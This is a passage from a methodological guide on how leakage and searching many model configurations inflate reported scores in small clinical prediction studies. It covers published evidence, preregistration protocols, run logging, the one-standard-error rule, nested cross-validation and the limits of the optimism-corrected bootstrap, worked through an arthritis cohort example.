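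This result reflects leakage as well as luck in selecting the best score. In the K-fold procedure, Vabalas and colleagues used all the samples to select 10 of the 50 features and tune the classifier before cross-validating.

They then tested feature selection and tuning separately. When only the feature selection used all the samples, accuracy was significantly above 50% at every sample size. When they selected features properly and only the tuning used all the samples, the excess was much smaller. With a support vector machine tuned over 49 settings, accuracy was significantly above 50% at 56% of the sample sizes. With logistic regression tuned over 20 settings, this happened at only 2% of the sizes, no more than expected by chance. The inflation that remains at 1,000 samples is therefore mostly due to leakage.

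The same distinction may explain why Vabalas and colleagues found more inflation with more features, while Demircioğlu found no such link. With leaky selection, every extra random feature is another chance to find one that happens to fit the test samples. Demircioğlu selected features inside each training part, so the test samples could not influence the selection.

Evidence is mixed on whether longer searches inflate scores more. When Vabalas and colleagues enlarged the support vector machine's grid from 4 settings to 400, its apparent accuracy on 100 samples of random numbers rose. A larger grid made no difference to logistic regression, perhaps because its predictions change little from one setting to the next. Schneider and colleagues describe two studies of automated searches with conflicting results. Fabris and Freitas, using 17 datasets, found inflated scores mainly on those with 1,000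 records or fewer, but no significant link between inflation and the number of search steps. Schröder and colleagues, using 64 datasets, did find a link when earlier scores guided the search. Guided searches also produced more inflation than random ones, though the configurations they selected did slightly better on new data. Since the expected inflation grows slowly with the number of configurations, a study of 17 datasets could easily miss the effect.

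### Patterns across published studies

If small cohorts inflate scores, published results should look better in small studies than in large ones. Vabalas and colleagues collected 55 studies that used machine learning to distinguish autistic from non-autistic people. The median sample size was 80. Larger studies tended to report lower accuracy, with a correlation of −0.70 between accuracy and the logarithm of sample size. In *Machine learning for medical imaging*, Varoquaux and Cheplygina (2022) found the same tendency in 478 studies of Alzheimer's disease, which they combined from six earlier reviews.

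More data should make a model better, so this pattern is suspicious. Vabalas and colleagues reproduced part of it in a simulation with real signal. Accuracy estimated with proper nested cross-validation rose with sample size and levelled off at about 77%, while the leaky procedure often gave 100% with fewer than 60 samples.

The surveys show only an association. Journals may be more willing to publish a small study when its result is impressive. Larger studies may also recruit a wider range of patients, who are harder to classify. Varoquaux and Cheplygina note that the larger Alzheimer's studies are closer to real clinical conditions. These explanations could all be true at once.

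Barnett, Onete and colleagues (2022), in *Genomic Machine Learning Meta-regression*, looked for links between reported performance and specific methods. They reviewed 41 studies, with 77 models predicting 27 disorders from genetic variants, and recorded how many settings the researchers had tuned in each model. When they analyzed this number alone, each additional tuned setting was associated with a reported AUC 0.02 higher.

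The link depended on study size. In a model that also adjusted for leakage and type of disorder, each tuned setting added about 0.04 in the smallest studies, and the fitted effect fell to zero at around 6,000 training participants. Larger studies reported higher AUCs for models with no tuned settings, as one would hope, but lower AUCs for heavily tuned models.

Inflation from searching would produce this pattern, but so could real improvement from tuning, and Barnett and colleagues say they cannot separate the two. Their measure of tuning is also indirect, because a team that tried two values for each of five settings counts as having tuned more than a team that tried a thousand values of one setting.

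The evidence on leakage is stronger. In 44% of the reviewed studies, researchers selected genetic variants using data that included the test participants, and this was associated with an AUC 0.16 higher after adjustment for the other factors. Researchers reused test data for tuning in 56% of studies, but this had no significant association with AUC on average. The later journal version, *Genomic Machine Learning Meta-regression* (2023), reports somewhat different results. It found leakage-prone feature selection in 46% of models and still links both that leakage and the number of tuned settings to higher reported performance.

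### Competitions with a hidden test set

Prediction contests offer evidence from searches by thousands of people. On Kaggle, a website that hosts such contests, competitors see their score on a public test set after each submission and can adjust their models. The final ranking is based on a private test set, whose scores stay hidden until the end. If competitors have fitted their models to chance patterns in the public set, scores should drop on the private one.

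Varoquaux and Cheplygina compared public and private scores in eight medical imaging contests. Only one, on outlining collapsed lungs in scans, showed a clear drop from public to private scores that was larger than the gap between the winner and a model at the top 10% mark. Five others showed no such drop, but their scores moved up or down between the two sets by more than that gap, so chance may explain much of the order of their leading models. In the remaining two, the winner's lead was larger than this variation.

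The contests show less inflation than the small cohorts, and their larger test sets are a likely reason. Varoquaux and Cheplygina cite a broader analysis of Kaggle contests by Roelofs and colleagues, which suggests that overfitting matters less once a test set has at least several thousand cases, but few clinical cohorts are that large.

A drop between the two sets can also have a different cause. *Report-Derived Labels* describes one entry to a 2026 Radiological Society of North America contest on detecting abnormalities in knee MRI scans.

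In *Report-Derived Labels, an Image Teacher and the Gap to Expert Labels* (2026), every submission scored 0.014 to 0.022 lower on the private set than on the public one. The drop was about the same for the entrant's own model and for combinations of models that other competitors had shared. This suggests that the private cases were harder, although competitors may also have tuned all of these models to the same public scores. The contest had 6,299 teams, but 1,297 finished with the same private score as the shared combinations, so there were fewer independent attempts than teams.

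## Deciding and recording what will be tried

A team can't estimate or correct the inflation in its best score unless it knows what it tried, and people don't remember a month of analysis accurately. Before fitting its first model, the team therefore needs a written plan and a log for recording every run.

### What counts as a try

A try is any analysis whose result could have changed what the team reports. All 4.8 million configurations in the arthritis search qualify, but so do many choices that appear nowhere in the search program:

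| Choice | Example in the arthritis cohort |
|---|---|
| Outcome definition | A 20% improvement in symptoms, or a fall of 1.2 points in DAS28, a standard score of disease activity |
| Time window | Response at three months, at six months or at any visit |
| Exclusions | Leaving out patients who also take steroids |
| Cohort size | Recruiting ten more patients after a disappointing score |
| Metric | AUC, or accuracy at one of several thresholds |
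| Random seed | Rerunning the analysis with a new split of the patients |
| Comparison | Choosing which older model the new one has to beat |
| Abandoned analysis | A neural network that scored 0.55 and never reached the paper |

Most of these come from *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023). *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) includes the decision about when to stop collecting data.

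Hofman and colleagues illustrate the problem with predictions of how widely a social media post will spread. A model that predicts whether a post will get at least ten re-posts is close to 100% accurate, mainly because few posts do. With the same data and specification, a model that predicts the number of re-posts explains only about 35% of the variation. A team that tried both could report only the first result and present it as a success.

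A handful of such choices can inflate a score more than thousands of small changes to settings. A new outcome definition changes which patients count as responders, so the chance error in the new score is less correlated with the error in the old one. With 50 patients in each group and no signal, the earlier formula gives an inflation in the best AUC of about 0.06 for ten analyses whose scores have a correlation of 0.5, compared with 0.05 for ten thousand configurations with a correlation of 0.95.

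Dropping an analysis because of a programming error does not in itself inflate the best score. But people look harder for errors when a result disappoints them, so the log should still record the run and the reason for dropping it.

### Apparent success on shuffled brain recordings

Hosseini, Powell and colleagues (2020), in *I tried a bunch of things*, showed how ordinary adjustments can produce a finding from data that contain none. They used EEG recordings from 24 people who had watched a stream of letters and reported the one or two digits that appeared among them. The classifier predicted from the recording whether a trial contained one digit or two. They shuffled the trial labels within each person, so no classifier could truly do better than chance.

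In their first experiment, they split the people at random into two groups of 12. On one group they scored 40 configurations (four classifiers with ten settings each) by five-fold cross-validation. They then tested the configuration with the highest AUC on the other group. Over 1,000 repetitions with fresh shuffles, the chosen configuration's AUC averaged 0.516 in the first group and 0.500 in the second.

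That inflation was considerable relative to the noise, at roughly one standard deviation of the scores in the second group. It looks small because each score was an average over 12 people and many moments in the recording, which left little noise. The formula gives about twice as much inflation for 40 independent configurations, so these 40 evidently had much of their chance error in common.

Even a small excess can look like a discovery. In one repetition, which Hosseini and colleagues picked by hand, the winning classifier stayed above chance for a long time after the digit appeared, and the result was significant on a standard test. Memory researchers could read this as a sign that the brain was holding the digit in memory. The same configuration gave no significant result in the other 12 people.

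The second experiment imitated an analyst who keeps making small improvements. A program reduced each trial to 64 frequency components and gave each component a weight close to 1. It scored ten sets of weights by cross-validation, kept the best, altered it slightly at random to make ten new sets, and continued for 400 rounds, trying 4,000 sets in all. The researchers ran this procedure 16 times, setting aside 15% of the trials each time. The final score was significantly above chance in all 16 runs on the data used for tuning, but in only one run on the set-aside trials. One in 16 is about what a 5% threshold should produce by chance. The significance test reshuffled the labels but kept the final weights, so it did not account for the 4,000 tries.

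Both experiments used cross-validation throughout, and a paper that described only the final analysis would have looked sound. In an informal survey of brain-classification studies, Hosseini and colleagues found that few reported taking any suitable precaution.

### Choosing the measure that favours a model

Survival models predict how long patients will go without an event such as death or relapse. Researchers usually score them with a concordance index, which resembles the AUC. Among pairs of patients in which one is known to have had the event first, it is the share in which the model assigned that patient the higher risk. The index has several versions, and papers often call all of them "the C-index".

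Sonabend, Bender and Vollmer (2022), in *Avoiding C-hacking when evaluating survival distribution predictions with discrimination measures*, fitted several models to two-thirds of a dataset of 300 rats and scored them on the rest. They compared Cox regression, the traditional method for survival data, with a random survival forest. The forest predicts a curve of survival probabilities for each rat, and most versions of the concordance index require the analyst to reduce that curve to a single risk value.

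| Measure | Cox regression | Random survival forest |
|---|---|---|
| Antolini's index, which uses the whole curve | 0.852 | 0.757 |
| Harrell's index, with risk added up over time | 0.859 | 0.878 |
| Harrell's index, at the time point that most favours the forest | 0.859 | 0.897 |

The fitted models are the same in every row, yet Cox regression scores clearly best in the first and is outperformed in the other two. An author could also compare the forest's 0.897 with the Cox model's 0.852 and call both numbers "the C-index", although they measure different things.

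Every number in the table comes from unseen rats, so scoring the models on unseen rats gave no protection. Sonabend and colleagues recommend choosing the index before any analysis, stating how predictions are converted into risks, and reporting every index calculated, all of which takes almost no extra work.

### Picking the best result without an outcome to predict

The same problem arises when researchers look for structure in data with no outcome to predict. In *Over-optimism in unsupervised microbiome analysis*, Ullmann, Peschel and colleagues (2023) imitated a researcher who tries several methods on gut bacteria data and keeps the most pleasing result. They drew two separate samples of equal size from the American Gut Project, a large public dataset, chose the best combination of methods on one sample and applied it to the other. They repeated this 50 times for each sample size.

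| Task | Combinations tried | Average drop, samples of 100 | Average drop, largest samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grouping bacteria to match their known families | 58 | 30.0% | 19.0% (4,000) |
| Finding many highly connected "hub" bacteria | 14 | 21.6% | 11.5% (4,000) |
| Finding a difference in bacterial networks after antibiotics | 14 | 25.0% | 18.6% (500) |
| Sorting people into distinct gut types | 31 | 20.0% | 7.2% (3,500) |

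The drops varied greatly between draws and did not shrink steadily as sample size increased. For the antibiotics task, the average drop was slightly larger with samples of 250 than with samples of 100. When Ullmann and colleagues cut the menus to three to five combinations, the drops tended to be smaller but mostly remained.

These results matter for prediction too. If the arthritis team sorted its patients into subtypes and then predicted the subtype, the count should include every sorting method the team tried.

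### Narrowing the search and masking the outcomes

The most direct way to reduce the inflation is to try fewer pipelines. Ullmann and colleagues suggest choosing methods from neutral comparison studies, which are run by researchers with no stake in any of the methods. These studies should use data from other patients, because a method that did well in an earlier paper on the same cohort may have benefited from the same luck. With fewer pipelines, the team may miss a better model. Wainer and Cawley found a real loss of accuracy when they relied on random forests alone.

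Fixing one outcome, one set of exclusions and one metric helps more than trimming a long list of settings. The clinical question should determine all three anyway, so fixing them sacrifices little real performance.

Before settling the plan, a team can still learn a lot from its data if somebody first masks the outcomes by shuffling them among the patients. The analysts can then see which measurements have gaps, notice that a laboratory changed its units, and test their code, but they cannot see which measurements are associated with response. They can also check for leakage. If a single configuration chosen in advance scores well above 0.5 on average over many shuffles, the code probably has a leak.

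Hosseini and colleagues describe how physicists also add an artificial signal to the masked data and tune the analysis to detect it. All the patients then remain available for the final analysis. But the real signal may look nothing like the artificial one, and researchers cannot tell from masked data which classifier suits the real signal.

### Writing a protocol

In a protocol, the team states what it will do before seeing any results. Hofman and colleagues propose writing it in two stages. Before training, the team records the question, the outcome, the predictors, the data, the metrics and the models for comparison. After choosing a model but before testing it, the team records the final settings and seeds, any departures from the first-stage plan, and whether anyone has already used the test data.

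The researchers tried this with six doctoral students in machine learning, who each had 90 minutes to predict depression in teenagers from a survey. Several students needed reminders to commit to one plan, and the researchers thought several would otherwise have tried two versions of the problem and kept the better one. One student registered a method of filling in missing data and came to prefer another, but kept to the first because of the protocol. Five of the six saw clear value in the procedure.

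But when asked what they would do after a disappointing test score, three of the six students described going back to the test data, which the protocol was meant to prevent. With only six students and no comparison group, the trial cannot show how much a protocol reduces inflation, but it suggests that some researchers also need to learn why the rule exists.

A protocol is weaker evidence when the team already knows the data, because that knowledge can shape both the hypotheses and the analysis. Bakker, a methodologist at Tilburg University, has presented a template for registering analyses of existing data. The arthritis team should state who has already analysed the cohort and what they found.

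Researchers are not currently required to register a machine-learning prediction study, according to *Clinical prediction models using machine learning in oncology* (Collins, Chester-Jones and colleagues, 2025). They can register one on ClinicalTrials.gov or the Open Science Framework, and can keep the details private until publication so that rivals cannot copy the idea. Reporting guidelines such as *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) help with the eventual paper, but a paper written after the study cannot prove what the team originally planned.

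### Logging work that nobody could plan

Much of this work is exploratory, and Ullmann and colleagues accept that exploratory researchers usually cannot specify the whole analysis in advance. Gallitto, Englert and colleagues (2025) make the same point about prediction in *External validation of machine learning models*. Ordinary preregistration fixes as many details as possible before data collection, but a modeller needs the data to choose the settings.

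The objection applies to a protocol that names a single model, but a protocol can instead list the configurations to be searched and the rule for choosing among them. Collins and colleagues add that the team can state in it which modelling decisions are still uncertain. If an unforeseen idea comes up later, the team can try it, log it and label it exploratory. This warns readers but doesn't correct the inflated score. Gallitto and colleagues propose that the team build the model freely, then register the finished model, with all its weights and processing steps, before testing it on new patients. This works well for teams that can recruit more patients.

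The log should be automatic, so that the function that trains a model also writes the record, before anyone sees the score. This matters all the more when an AI agent can start thousands of runs overnight. Here is a specimen entry for an unplanned run by the arthritis team:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Run | 121 |
| Started | 3 November 2026, 14:07 UTC, by hand |
| Versions | Protocol 1; code 5e2a9d1; data file b07f44c |
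| Patients | 94, of whom 48 responders; 6 on high-dose steroids left out |
| Outcome | Fall of more than 1.2 points in DAS28 at six months |
| Configuration | Median filling, standard scaling, top 10 features by univariate ranking, logistic regression with penalty 0.1, seed 1 |
| Scoring | Five-fold cross-validation, five repeats |
| Result | AUC 0.71 (0.67 for the same configuration on all 100 patients) |
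| In the protocol? | No |
| Reason for the run | Run 58 had ranked several steroid users wrongly |
| Decision | Report as exploratory; main analysis unchanged |

The most important field in each run's record is the reason for the run. Without it, a reader might assume the analyst excluded steroid users for medical reasons, when the analyst thought of excluding them only after seeing which patients the model got wrong.

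The log should also keep each configuration's predictions for all patients, because some methods of correcting the best score need them. For 4.8 million configurations and 100 patients, that is 480 million numbers, which fit in about 2 gigabytes.

Recent machine-learning studies show how to make such records harder to alter. *Natural Ungrokking* (2026) committed its metrics and thresholds to version control before the relevant data existed or anyone had read them, and it lists later changes as dated amendments. The code in *Readable Is Not Steerable* (2026) opened sealed test data only if the protocol was on record and unmodified. *Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* (2026) gives the exact time its protocol was finalized and a hash, a string of characters that changes if anyone edits the file. Readers can use the hash to check a copy of the protocol, but the time comes only from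 the researchers' private repository, whereas a public registry would have supplied an independent date.

### Publishing every score

With a complete log, a team can publish the distribution of all its scores and mark where the winner falls, which helps readers judge how much of the winner's lead is luck. In the two earlier searches of a thousand configurations, the winners were truly 0.07 and 0.01 better than the average configuration. The standard deviation of all the scores would be 0.040 in the first search and 0.028 in the second, while the luck specific to each configuration had a standard deviation of 0.026 in both. From these figures, a reader could see that luck accounted for most of the spread in the second search.

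The team can estimate how much luck inflated the best score by resampling the patients in its saved predictions. This estimate will still be misleading if it leaves out analyses that somebody ran by hand.

### Preferring a simpler configuration

When many configurations score almost equally well, a team may prefer a simple one. Under the one-standard-error rule, it subtracts the highest score's standard error from that score and chooses the simplest configuration that scores above the result. *Exhuming nonnegative garrote from oblivion using suitable initial estimates* (2022) traces the rule to work on decision trees by Breiman and colleagues in 1984. *Cross-Validated Off-Policy Evaluation* (2024) presents it as a way to avoid choosing poor candidates that score highest by luck.

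In the arthritis cohort, a best AUC of 0.78 would have a standard error of about 0.046, so every configuration above 0.73 would be eligible. These could be a large share of the configurations tried. The team must therefore rank its configurations by simplicity in advance, because choosing freely among the eligible ones would be another search.

The line may also be too low. Chance affects the configurations' scores in similar ways, so the difference between two scores is less noisy than either score. With a correlation of 0.8, the standard error of the difference is 0.029, which would raise the line to 0.75. *Resonance Statistics-Informed Fitting Applied to Automated Cross Section Evaluation* (2026), a nuclear physics paper, uses a modified rule for this reason. The original rule chose models with far too few resonances, the peaks in a nucleus's response to incoming particles.

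Choosing a simpler model can also make predictions less accurate. In a simulation in *Lasso tuning through the flexible-weighted bootstrap* (2019), the one-standard-error rule chose models half the size of those with the lowest error. Chen and Yang (2021), in *The One Standard Error Rule for Model Selection*, found that the rule usually helped identify the relevant variables when there were few of them, but often made predictions worse. They also found that the usual estimate of the standard error could be wrong by 50–100% in either direction. The rule therefore suits a team that wants a cheap test with few measurements better than one that wants the most accurate predictions. With or without the rule, the chosen configuration's cross-validated score is still not a fair estimate of its performance on new patients.

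### A protocol for the cohort of 100

The arthritis team wants a test that needs few measurements. Its protocol could fit in one paragraph:

> The aim is to predict which of 100 patients with rheumatoid arthritis will respond to the drug, using 200 measurements taken before the first dose. Responders are patients whose DAS28 has fallen by more than 1.2 points at six months; anyone who stops the drug earlier counts as a non-responder. All 100 patients stay in the analysis. The search covers two ways to fill in missing values, one scaling method, two feature selectors, three numbers of features (5, 10 and 20) and two classifiers (logistic regression and random forest) with five settings each. This makes 120 configurations, all run with seed 1, and an appendix lists every value. Every step that learns from the data is fitted only on the training folds. The score is the AUC from five-fold cross-validation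 with five repeats. The team will choose the simplest configuration whose score is within one standard error of the highest, using the standard error of the difference between the two scores. Configurations with fewer features count as simpler; if the number of features is equal, logistic regression counts as simpler than random forest. Any remaining tie goes to the higher AUC. The main result will be the AUC from nested cross-validation, which repeats this entire search and choice. The team will log every run, publish all 120 scores, and label any other analysis exploratory.

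Even this modest search needs the nested score. With 50 patients in each group, no signal and a correlation of 0.8 between scores, the best of 120 configurations would have an AUC of 0.57 on average.

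## Repeating the whole search inside cross-validation

Nested cross-validation, which will supply the arthritis team's main result, keeps the test patients out of both the whole search and the fitting of each model. Varma and Simon made the method known to cancer researchers, but the statistician Mervyn Stone had already described it in the 1970s, as *Cross-validation pitfalls when selecting and assessing regression and classification models* points out.

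### The procedure

For the arthritis cohort, with 50 responders among 100 patients and ten outer folds, the steps are:

1. Divide the patients into ten groups of ten, with five responders in each. All records from one patient go into the same group.
2. Set one group aside and run the entire search on the other 90 patients. The search includes every step that learns from the data, from filling gaps to choosing the winning configuration. It scores configurations by its own inner cross-validation, for example in five parts of 18 patients.
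3. Refit the winning configuration on all 90 patients.
4. Use that model to predict the outcomes of the ten patients set aside.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for each of the other nine groups. Every patient then has one prediction, from a model whose development did not involve that patient.
6. Calculate the AUC from all 100 predictions together, or calculate it within each group and average the ten results.

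The two options in step 6 can give different answers. Pooling compares patients who were scored by different models, while each of the ten separate AUCs is calculated from only 25 pairs. Baygin and colleagues prefer pooling because readers can recompute the result from the saved predictions. The team should choose one option in its protocol, because picking the higher figure afterwards would count as another try.

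### What the score describes

Each of the ten rounds may produce a different winner, perhaps a logistic regression on five measurements in one and a random forest on 20 in another. The nested score therefore estimates how well the search turns the records of about 90 patients into a model, rather than how well any single model performs.

To get a model for the clinic, the team runs the same search once more on all 100 patients and keeps the winner. This last run gives no new estimate of performance, so the team reports the nested score alongside the final model. The team should not keep the model from the outer round with the highest score, because that score depends on only ten patients. If the search selects very different configurations in different rounds, it is unstable, which is also worth reporting.

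Even without a search, a cross-validated score is a weak guide to how well a team's particular model will perform. *Cross-validation* (Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani, 2021) proves this for linear regression fitted by least squares with normally distributed noise. For a given set of predictor values, the cross-validated error depends only on the residuals, the gaps between the outcomes and the fitted line, while the model's true error depends only on its fitted coefficients. The residuals and coefficients are statistically independent, so an unusually good score does not mean that this dataset produced an unusually good model. The score is better understood as an estimate of the average performance of models built in the same way on other cohorts of the same size.

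### What it costs

With K outer folds, k inner folds and N configurations, the program fits K × (k × N + 1) models, where the 1 is the refit in step 3. Searching a million configurations takes 5 million fits in ordinary five-fold cross-validation and 50 million when ten outer folds are added. The final search on all patients adds another 5 million.

The times below assume 48 models a second, the speed that JADBio reached on the colorectal cancer cohort:

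| Search | Fits in one search | Fits with ten outer folds | Time for the nested run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 configurations, five-fold, repeated five times | 3,000 | 30,010 | 10 minutes |
| 1 million configurations, five-fold | 5 million | 50 million | 12 days |
| 4.8 million configurations, five-fold | 24 million | 240 million | 58 days |

In 2009 Boulesteix and Strobl thought that using nested cross-validation to choose both the classification method and its settings would take an extremely large amount of computation. This is no longer a serious objection for a search as small as the one in the protocol.

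Trying fewer configurations shortens a large search. Baygin and colleagues work through a grid of five settings with four values each, which gives 1,024 configurations. With ten outer and five inner folds, the full grid takes 51,210 fits. Sampling 100 configurations at random reduces this to 5,010, and trying 64 widely spaced configurations followed by 16 more near the best of them takes 4,010. Using three inner folds instead of five saves only 40% of the fits and makes comparisons between configurations noisier.

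Another way is to discard weak configurations early. Suppose the program scores a million configurations on the first inner fold, keeps the better half, scores those on the second fold, and continues in this way. It then needs 1.9 million fits in each outer round instead of 5 million. But the cohort is small, so the first cut depends on only 18 patients. With nine responders and nine non-responders, the standard error of an AUC is about 0.14 when there is no signal, so the first cut will discard some good configurations by chance.

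Discarding configurations early may lead to a worse model, but it does not bias the nested score if it is done separately inside each outer round. Using the outer results to decide which configurations to drop brings back the bias that nesting is meant to remove. The nested run must also use the same search that produces the final model, because a score from a search of 10,000 configurations does not apply to a search of a million. Teams that lack the computing time for the full procedure can use corrections that reuse saved predictions instead of retraining models.

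### The founding evidence

Varma and Simon tested nesting on their simulated datasets of 40 samples and 6,000 features. When the features contained no signal, the lowest cross-validated error averaged 37.8% for shrunken centroids and 41.7% for the support vector machine, although the true error was 50%. Nested cross-validation of the shrunken centroids gave an average error of 54.2%. When they added signal by shifting ten features in one class, the nested estimate for the support vector machine averaged 35.3%, compared with a true error of 32.0%.

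The paper's abstract gives 38% as the share of signal-free datasets in which the support vector machine's error fell below 30%, but its results table gives 22.2%. The table also shows that the error was understated by more than 20 percentage points in 25.3% of these datasets, which fits the lower figure much better.

Both nested estimates were slightly pessimistic. Varma and Simon attribute this to leaving out one sample at a time, and so training on 39 samples instead of 40. That is plausible for the data with signal, but a fortieth sample cannot help when there is no signal to learn. The more likely cause in that case is that leaving out one sample from two groups of 20 makes its class the minority in the training set, which biases the classifier towards the wrong class. Outer folds with the same share of responders as the whole cohort avoid this imbalance.

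McLachlan, Chevelu and Zhu (2008) applied the method to real patients in *Correcting for selection bias via cross-validation in the classification of microarray data*. Their data covered 5,422 genes in the tumours of 78 women with breast cancer, 34 of whom developed metastases within five years. They trained a support vector machine, discarded the lowest-weighted genes (about half of the total), and repeated both steps until one gene was left, which gave 14 sizes of gene set to choose from. When they chose the genes separately in each fold, a set size of eight tied for the lowest error.

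| Steps repeated inside each fold | Estimated error |
|---|---|
| Fitting the classifier to eight genes chosen on all 78 patients | 0.15 |
| Choosing the eight genes and fitting the classifier | 0.29 |
| Choosing the number of genes, choosing the genes and fitting the classifier | 0.37 |

Removing leakage raised the error from 0.15 to 0.29. It rose further to 0.37, with about six more patients misclassified, when the best of 14 results was no longer the one reported. Predicting that no patient would develop metastases would have given an error of 0.44, so most of the apparent advantage over that baseline disappeared.

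Part of the second rise may be due to chance, because McLachlan and colleagues used a single split of a small cohort. In a larger group of 240 patients, the same correction raised the lowest error only from 0.26 to 0.28.

### Two studies from 2026

Zou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *XOmiVAE-Inspired Transcriptomic Analysis of Chronic Pruritus of Unknown Origin*, reran their analysis after noticing a leak. They used a public dataset of gene activity in twelve skin samples, four from people with chronic itch of unknown cause, four from people with atopic dermatitis (a form of eczema) and four from healthy people. In each round of cross-validation, the program chose 700 genes using the training samples but gave priority to a list of genes that the team had drawn up from all twelve samples. On average, 480 of the 700 came from that list.

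When the program rebuilt the list inside each round, the AUC for telling unexplained itch from dermatitis fell from 0.956 to 0.741. The AUC for telling unexplained itch from healthy skin stayed at 1.000. With only four samples in each group, even a perfect score is limited evidence, because a random ordering of the eight samples would produce one once in 70 times. When Zou and colleagues shuffled the diagnoses and reran everything, the program reached 1.000 in about 2% of 300 shuffles. For itch against dermatitis, it matched or beat its result with the real diagnoses in about 14%.

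The choice of genes was unstable. Only five of the 201 genes on the final list appeared in at least 80% of the lists that the team rebuilt from resampled data. The number of genes that passed one of the first filters ranged from 50 to 903, depending on which single sample was left out.

*BIMS-GA* (Saeheaw, 2026) used a genetic algorithm to choose 20 genes that distinguish pancreatic tumours from non-tumour tissue. The algorithm starts with 40 random gene sets, then combines and alters the better ones over 80 generations. On all 130 samples, the chosen set had a cross-validated AUC of 0.9418. When Saeheaw repeated both the initial gene screening and the genetic algorithm inside each of five outer folds, the pooled AUC was 0.8855, 0.0563 lower. The average of the five folds' AUCs was 0.8941.

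The nested analysis did not exactly repeat the procedure behind the published gene set, because it used one run of the algorithm in each fold, whereas the published set contains the genes on which ten runs agreed. Applying the agreement rule inside the folds gave a pooled AUC of 0.8646, although Saeheaw says that the rule cannot be evaluated there on equal terms.

Saeheaw ran the same nested test on 14 other selection methods. All 15 methods scored between 0.877 and 0.900, and the genetic algorithm ranked thirteenth. The gene sets chosen in the five folds shared between 1 and 18 of their 20 genes with the published set.

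The drop in Zou and colleagues' study came mainly from removing leakage. Saeheaw's drop reflects both the luck of the genetic algorithm's search and leakage from screening the genes on all 130 samples, so neither drop measures the luck of the search alone.

### Mistakes that spoil a nested score

Nested cross-validation prevents inflation only from the steps repeated inside the outer folds. The most common mistake is to choose features beforehand. McLachlan and colleagues used data from a breast cancer study that had published a signature of 70 genes chosen using all 78 patients. Starting from those 70, they obtained an error of 0.19 with 32 genes. When they chose the top 70 afresh in each fold, the error with 32 genes was 0.35. A team that receives only the 70 selected genes cannot make this correction, because it lacks measurements for the other genes.

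Splitting one patient's records between folds causes a similar problem. Baygin and colleagues constructed an example with 600 EEG segments from 30 people, in which a random split gives 97.0% accuracy and leaving out one person at a time gives 71.0%. The inner folds, like the outer ones, must keep each person's records together. Otherwise the search may favour configurations that recognise individuals, and the outer score will be a fair estimate of a worse model's performance.

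Duplicates can be hard to spot in public data. Saeheaw had planned to add a second series of 90 samples, but all 90 turned out to be copies of samples in the first series under new accession numbers. If both series had been kept, the same sample could have appeared in both the training and test parts of a fold.

A team can also bias a correct nested analysis by changing the search after seeing the result. Suppose the arthritis team gets a nested AUC of 0.62, adds a new classifier, tries again, and stops after five versions of the search. The team is now using the nested score to choose between versions. If none of the five has any real signal and their scores have a correlation of 0.8, the best score will be about 0.03 too high on average. The program cannot repeat the team's judgement inside each fold, so the team should log all five results and report them in the paper.

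Nesting is unnecessary if the team fixed the whole pipeline before seeing any results. Researchers disagree about whether nesting helps a team choose a better algorithm, but that question is separate from whether the reported score is fair.

### How uncertain the nested score is

Many papers report the average score across folds with a margin based on the spread between the fold scores. This margin is usually too small because the folds are not independent. Any two of the ten outer training sets share 80 of the arthritis team's 100 patients, and each patient's data helps train the models that predict patients in the other folds.

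Bates and colleagues show where the extra uncertainty comes from. For n patients in K folds, the variance of the average error is

a₁/n + (n/K − 1)a₂/n + (n − n/K)a₃/n,

where a₁ is the variance of one patient's error, a₂ is the covariance between the errors of two patients in the same fold, and a₃ is the covariance between those of two patients in different folds. The simplest standard error treats all the patients' errors as independent and so keeps only the first term. A standard error calculated from the spread of the fold scores takes account of a₂ but still misses the contribution of a₃, which is usually positive.

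These covariances can matter even when they are tiny, because there are so many pairs of patients. Bates and colleagues simulated 90 patients with 1,000 features, four of them related to the outcome, and fitted a logistic regression without tuning. Intervals that should have missed the true error 10% of the time missed it 31% of the time, and needed to be about 1.6 times as wide. If a₂ and a₃ are equal, a correlation of less than 0.02 between two patients' errors is enough to explain this shortfall in width.

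Bates and colleagues cite a proof by Bengio and Grandvalet that no unbiased estimate of the variance can be computed from one run of cross-validation. Bates and colleagues instead rerun cross-validation on many subsets of the data to estimate its error directly, and in their experiments the resulting intervals had approximately the right coverage. They also call this method nested cross-validation, but they use it to produce an interval and did not study its use for choosing settings. It is slow even for one configuration, and *Fast Computation of Nested Cross-Validation for Penalized Regression* (2026) offers a faster version for one family of models.

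Repeating the nested procedure with new splits or seeds makes the result depend less on any one split or seed, but it adds no patients. Zou and colleagues report an AUC of 0.741 with a standard deviation of 0.031 over 20 random seeds. With four samples in each group, Hanley and McNeil's approximation gives a standard error of about 0.19, about six times as large. The standard deviation measures how much the AUC changes when the same twelve samples are analyzed again with a different seed.

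For the arthritis team, a nested AUC of 0.66 would have a standard error of at least 0.054, giving a 95% interval of roughly 0.55 to 0.77. If the interval had to be 1.6 times as wide, as in the simulation, it would run from 0.49 to 0.83. An estimate from a cohort of 100 can therefore be nearly unbiased but too imprecise to show whether the model is useless or good.

### Why the optimism-corrected bootstrap can fail

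Many clinical papers use the optimism-corrected bootstrap instead of nesting. The team fits a model to all its patients and scores it on the same patients, which gives the apparent AUC. It then draws a sample of equal size from the cohort with replacement, so that some patients appear several times and others not at all. It fits a model to this sample and scores it on both the sample and the original cohort. The sample score minus the cohort score estimates the optimism. The team averages this difference over several hundred samples and subtracts the average from the apparent AUC.

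This approach has worked well for logistic regression with a few predictors. Coley, Liao and colleagues (2023) explain in *Empirical evaluation of internal validation methods for prediction in large-scale clinical data* that it can fail badly for flexible models because a bootstrap sample contains on average 63.2% of the original patients. The second score therefore mostly tests the model on patients used to train it.

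A random forest can reproduce its training data almost perfectly. Suppose it ranks every pair of patients correctly if it has trained on at least one of them. Only pairs in which it has seen neither patient then provide a real test, and these make up 0.368², or 13.5%, of all pairs. If the forest's true AUC on new patients is A, the "corrected" AUC comes out at about

1 − 0.135 × (1 − A).

A forest that can only guess, with A = 0.5, would get a corrected AUC of 0.93.

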